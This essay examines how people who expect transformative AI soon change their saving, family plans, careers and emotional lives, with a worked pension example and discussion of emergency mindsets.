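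Soares stopped paying into his 401(k), a tax-favoured American workplace pension, when he left Google to work full-time on AI alignment, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. AGI hasn't arrived in the ten years since, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because he wouldn't have needed the money for decades. He may also have other savings.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has avoided his 401(k) too. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* (2025) reported that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Hendrycks gave the more practical reason that he wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster.

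These decisions can spread among colleagues. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* is a Londoner's diary of growing worry about AI between 2017 and 2023. At a party, an alignment researcher told the diarist that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into their pension. He offered no new evidence about AI, but the diarist spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay in less too. Several people who replied to the diary said they were still saving.

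The nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation are a discouraging precedent. Mowshowitz recalls that they were known for not paying into their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But nuclear war never came, and those who lived to retire had missed years of saving.

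Elon Musk also tells people not to bother saving, but for the opposite reason. He expects AI to create a world of abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at Wharton, objected that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share of it (Dagens PS). The columnist Allison Schrager argued in Bloomberg (2026) that nobody knows which future is coming, and that the purpose of saving is to hedge against this uncertainty.

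### What it costs to be wrong about a pension

Suppose Ruth is 35 and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will radically change the world within five years. She saves $10,000 a year, 15% of her income, to retire at 65. She could stop for five years and spend the money instead. If savings grow by 4% a year above inflation, the outcomes in today's money are roughly these.

| | Money still matters when she is 65 | Her savings become worthless within five years |
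|---|---|---|
| She keeps saving | She has $144,000 from these five years | She went without $50,000 of spending |
| She stops | She lacks the $144,000 but enjoyed an extra $50,000 | She enjoyed an extra $50,000 and lost nothing |

If Ruth stops saving and the world carries on, she can largely repair the mistake by saving about $13,500 a year from the age of 40. She couldn't recover any contributions her employer would have made, and if the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, the gap at 65 grows to about $217,000. If she keeps saving and the change comes, she can't get back the slightly better holidays or shorter working hours she gave up for five years.

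The table isn't enough to decide how much Ruth should save, because a dollar at 65 isn't worth the same to her as a dollar now. Economists often assume that doubling someone's spending adds the same amount of satisfaction whether they start rich or poor. On that assumption, if 15% is the right share for Ruth to save in a world without AI, and *q* is the chance that the money will still be useful, she should save 0.15*q* / (0.85 + 0.15*q*) of her income. A *q* of 70% gives 11%, or about $7,300 a year. Her 30% chance of radical change is therefore a reason to keep saving but to save about a quarter less.

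Ruth probably also sees some chance of radical change between the ages of 40 and 65. If that lowers *q* to 40%, she should save about $4,400 a year. It would make sense for her to stop saving altogether only if she were nearly certain that the money would be useless.

Radical change could also make her savings more valuable. She might lose her job to AI and still have rent to pay, which is why Gleave saves more. He has put part of his money into companies that could profit from AI, such as the chipmaker Micron, and keeps about half in broad global funds. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on those shares but to have many years of wages to make up for it. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* mentions a similar argument, that people should save more than usual because share prices don't yet reflect short timelines. Gleave's plan would fail if a crash in AI shares also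 cost him his job, which could happen if his organisation's donors own the same shares.

Workers in general don't seem to respond as Gleave does. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that people who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less than others. They may have had less money to spare, or they may have expected to lose their jobs soon. The finding is about worry over job loss, so it doesn't show what people do when they expect superintelligence.

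Ruth also has more options than saving or spending. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman argues that money in American retirement accounts is easier to reach than it sounds. With some types of account, savers can take out their own contributions early without paying more tax. Others can arrange regular withdrawals before retirement age or, if an emergency forces them to, take the money now and pay the tax later. The accounts also protect savings from many creditors. If Ruth mainly wants money she can reach, as Hendrycks did, she may be able to get it without giving up the account. People in countries with stricter pension rules have a harder choice.

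### Children, careers and places to live

In two forum threads, one on LessWrong and one on a forum for effective altruists, people answered a question about what short timelines had changed in their lives. The respondents were self-selected, and someone who had moved country or started taking antidepressants had more to write about than someone who had carried on as before.

Several people in the LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* had saved less and spent more. One person had been sacrificing a lot of comfort to retire early, and stopped. A particle physicist was moving into alignment research. Another person had got back together with a former partner after concluding that they might be dead in ten years. Some changes were very small. For example, someone decided against a mouth guard because the damage from grinding their teeth would take years to matter.

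A newly qualified doctor in India gave the most detailed answer. The doctor expected AI to cause mass unemployment, thought India could not afford to support everyone who lost work, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years. They ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years, and preferred psychiatry to radiology because patients might still want a human. These plans were mostly for the case where AI progressed slowly, since the doctor thought nobody could hide from a hostile superintelligence and that a friendly one would fix everything.

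It is sensible for people to plan for the less dramatic futures, where their preparations would make a difference, because they can do little to prepare for extinction. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?* suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on precautions, such as enough food and medicine for a week or two, and then going back to preventing the disaster.

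Decisions about children are much harder to undo. Ruth can catch up on her pension at 40, but a couple who wait ten years may no longer be able to have a child. In the effective altruists' thread, one parent wrote that in 2020 they had put off having a second child because of their timelines, although they and their wife both badly wanted one. A child born the following year would be about five now. The parent was also spending two thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their family lived in Boston, and said they would not do this if they expected AGI in thirty years.

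Krueger has chosen not to have children. The Indian doctor planned to have them despite thinking they would probably die in childhood, reasoning that a short life can still be worth living. People who agree on the forecast can reach either conclusion because they disagree about whether it is fair to have a child whose life may be short. Parents who expect a long transition also have to consider how they would support a family without work.

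AI is rarely the only reason people wait to have children. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* describes an American couple who postponed having children because of wildfires, house prices and politics, and reports that US births have fallen by about 23% since 2007. Much of that fall came before most people had heard of short AI timelines, so someone who says AI made them wait might have waited anyway.

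### What to change in an emergency

Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that teaches people to reason better, had met people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she suggested first asking how long the emergency will last and how well you know what to do about it.

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, exercise or time with friends, which Salamon calls borrowing from the future. This may help with a task due in five hours, but it will probably hurt a project that lasts a year. Suppose a researcher can work 45 hours a week indefinitely, or 60 hours a week for a year followed by six months of burnout without work and a return to 45. The overworked researcher is ahead until month 16 and behind from then on. Overwork would make sense only if the deadline were less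 than 16 months away, and even then tired people make more mistakes.

Salamon's second question matters more to her own view. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows what extra hours at a dull job will achieve. She thought people working on AI risk mostly didn't know what their extra work would achieve, so general strengths such as scientific skill and deep friendships were more likely to help than one more exhausting project. She had seen people burn out on machine learning internships that she doubted would help much. She also opposed putting off romance and children to work on AI risk, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

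Urgency can also make people overlook options. A reviewer of her post admitted to being drawn to situations where every move is forced, because an emergency leaves no awkward tradeoffs to think about. Someone who expects AGI in two years may feel that taking the first job at an AI company is the only choice, and that spending a month comparing it with other work would be irresponsible. The reviewer also noticed that calling something an emergency is a good way to get people's attention, and became more doubtful when others did it.

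Checking is one of the first things people cut when they're in a hurry. A week's check takes about 2% of a year-long project, so it is worth doing if there is a 5% chance that it will catch a mistake that would make the project worthless. With only a month left, the same check would take about a quarter of the time and might not be worth it. Most short timelines are measured in years, so they rarely justify skipping a week's check.

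Urgency is most dangerous when it seems to excuse breaking ordinary rules. Someone who thinks everyone may die in 2028 can easily decide it is fine to mislead a journalist, break a promise or steal a company's documents. Even if this is occasionally right, many people will make the same judgement. If 50 people each have a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that the emergency justifies a serious crime, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will commit it. Everyone who works on AI safety could then lose the public's trust. Salamon lists honesty and well-founded trust in each other's words among the things most worth having as AI approaches, and both are hard to rebuild quickly.

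### When haste is right

Real emergencies justify speed, and waiting for certainty can do great harm. The London diary describes after-work drinks in January 2020, where a government economist said everyone was overreacting to a new virus in China. The diarist suspected that doing too little would be far worse than doing too much, but said nothing. A few weeks later, the diarist rolled their eyes at a housemate carrying crates of tinned food upstairs. Britain was soon in lockdown. The housemate had also risked very little, because they could have eaten the food even if no disaster came.

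Salamon's questions can also justify haste. If a legislator will vote on an AI bill next week, an adviser who finds a serious mistake in it should probably cancel dinner and miss some sleep, because the deadline is close and the remedy is clear. The people responding to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also had to act quickly, whatever they thought about AGI, but neither case requires anyone to keep up that pace until 2029.

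She was writing in July 2022, when she thought the period of highest risk might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. People who now expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 have less time to build general abilities. Some of them also have a clearer idea of what to do, because there are now specific laws to draft and companies that have promised to let in outside evaluators. For them, her argument for a nearly normal life is now weaker. It still applies to the many people who are frightened but have found nothing useful to do.

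Emergencies can justify breaking some rules. An ambulance driver may go through a red light, but the public agreed to that exception beforehand, and other drivers can hear the siren. A worried employee at an AI company is better off if a lawful way to report a danger already exists. Without one, they have to decide alone and under pressure whether their case justifies breaking the rules.

### Living by a different calendar

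People with short timelines can feel lonely even when nobody argues with them. A machine learning student told the London diarist in 2021 that nobody in the lab took the danger seriously, which felt "really lonely and a bit crazy". A newcomer to AI safety described sharing their worries with friends and family, who looked concerned for them. The newcomer began to soften what they said, and conversations they used to love meant less to them. Their friends were planning holidays and weddings, while the newcomer expected advanced AI to arrive soon.

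Others compared the experience to a serious diagnosis that everyone shares but few will believe. One person in the effective altruists' thread had sought counselling after their timeline shortened by about twenty years within months, and said antidepressants had helped. Another had worse insomnia for several months. *Reflections on AI Timelines* describes its author wondering whether their next meeting with people they saw only every couple of years would be the last.

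Some people felt better. One LessWrong user wrote that short timelines "did wonders for my mental health" because the user dreaded slow decline more than a dramatic end, though they thought age and wisdom had probably helped too. The lonely machine learning student later left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him, so his misery may have come more from the lab than from the forecast.

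All of this is testimony, and the people giving it can't be sure of the cause. In February 2023, the London diarist felt a sense of doom most mornings and blamed it on AI, as well as the dark winter, a tendency to worry and a lack of future funding. To measure how short timelines affect wellbeing, researchers would have to follow people before and after their forecasts changed and compare them with similar people whose forecasts stayed the same.

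*Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Beril, 2026) reports a Pew survey from June in which 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39% in 2024. Such polls measure attitudes to AI, and a person can be more concerned than excited without losing sleep over it.

### Working fast and living slowly

*A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, by a blogger called Sarah, distinguishes a Fast World, in which everything may change within a few years, from a Slow World, in which there is always next year. She argues that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in the Fast World but not live in it, as a way to manage the strain.

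Sarah's main reason concerns other people. Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means imagining decades of marriage, and grieving for someone means imagining many years without them. Privately expecting much less time makes both feel smaller. Sarah also fears that people with short timelines will come to pity teenagers on their way to school or colleagues with ten-year plans, which would be arrogant even if the forecast were right and worse if it were wrong.

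She thinks the Slow World also protects people from bad decisions. Someone who sees every chance as one of the last may spend money, drink or have sex in ways they later regret, and may overlook anything whose benefits take years to appear. She also likes an uneventful life, with coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend. She cites C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be doing ordinary human things when it arrived.

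One objection is that this is denial. Sarah admits it, and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Denial could be harmful if it lasted through a decision that depends on AI timelines, such as whether to borrow heavily for a long degree. It could also make the danger easier to ignore at work, because few people can believe one thing at work and another at home.

But most people with short timelines need much less self-deception than Sarah suggests. Ruth gives a 30% chance of radical change within five years, so she thinks her friend's fifth wedding anniversary will probably take place in a fairly familiar world. She can look forward to it without pretending. Soares would have to pretend more, since he thinks humanity will probably be gone within ten years.

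Ruth could revisit her forecast only once or twice a year and whenever she faces a choice that is hard to reverse. She would still notice if her estimate of the chance of radical change rose from 30% to 60%. She might then save less and take a trip she had been putting off, but she would have no reason to treat her friend's wedding any differently.
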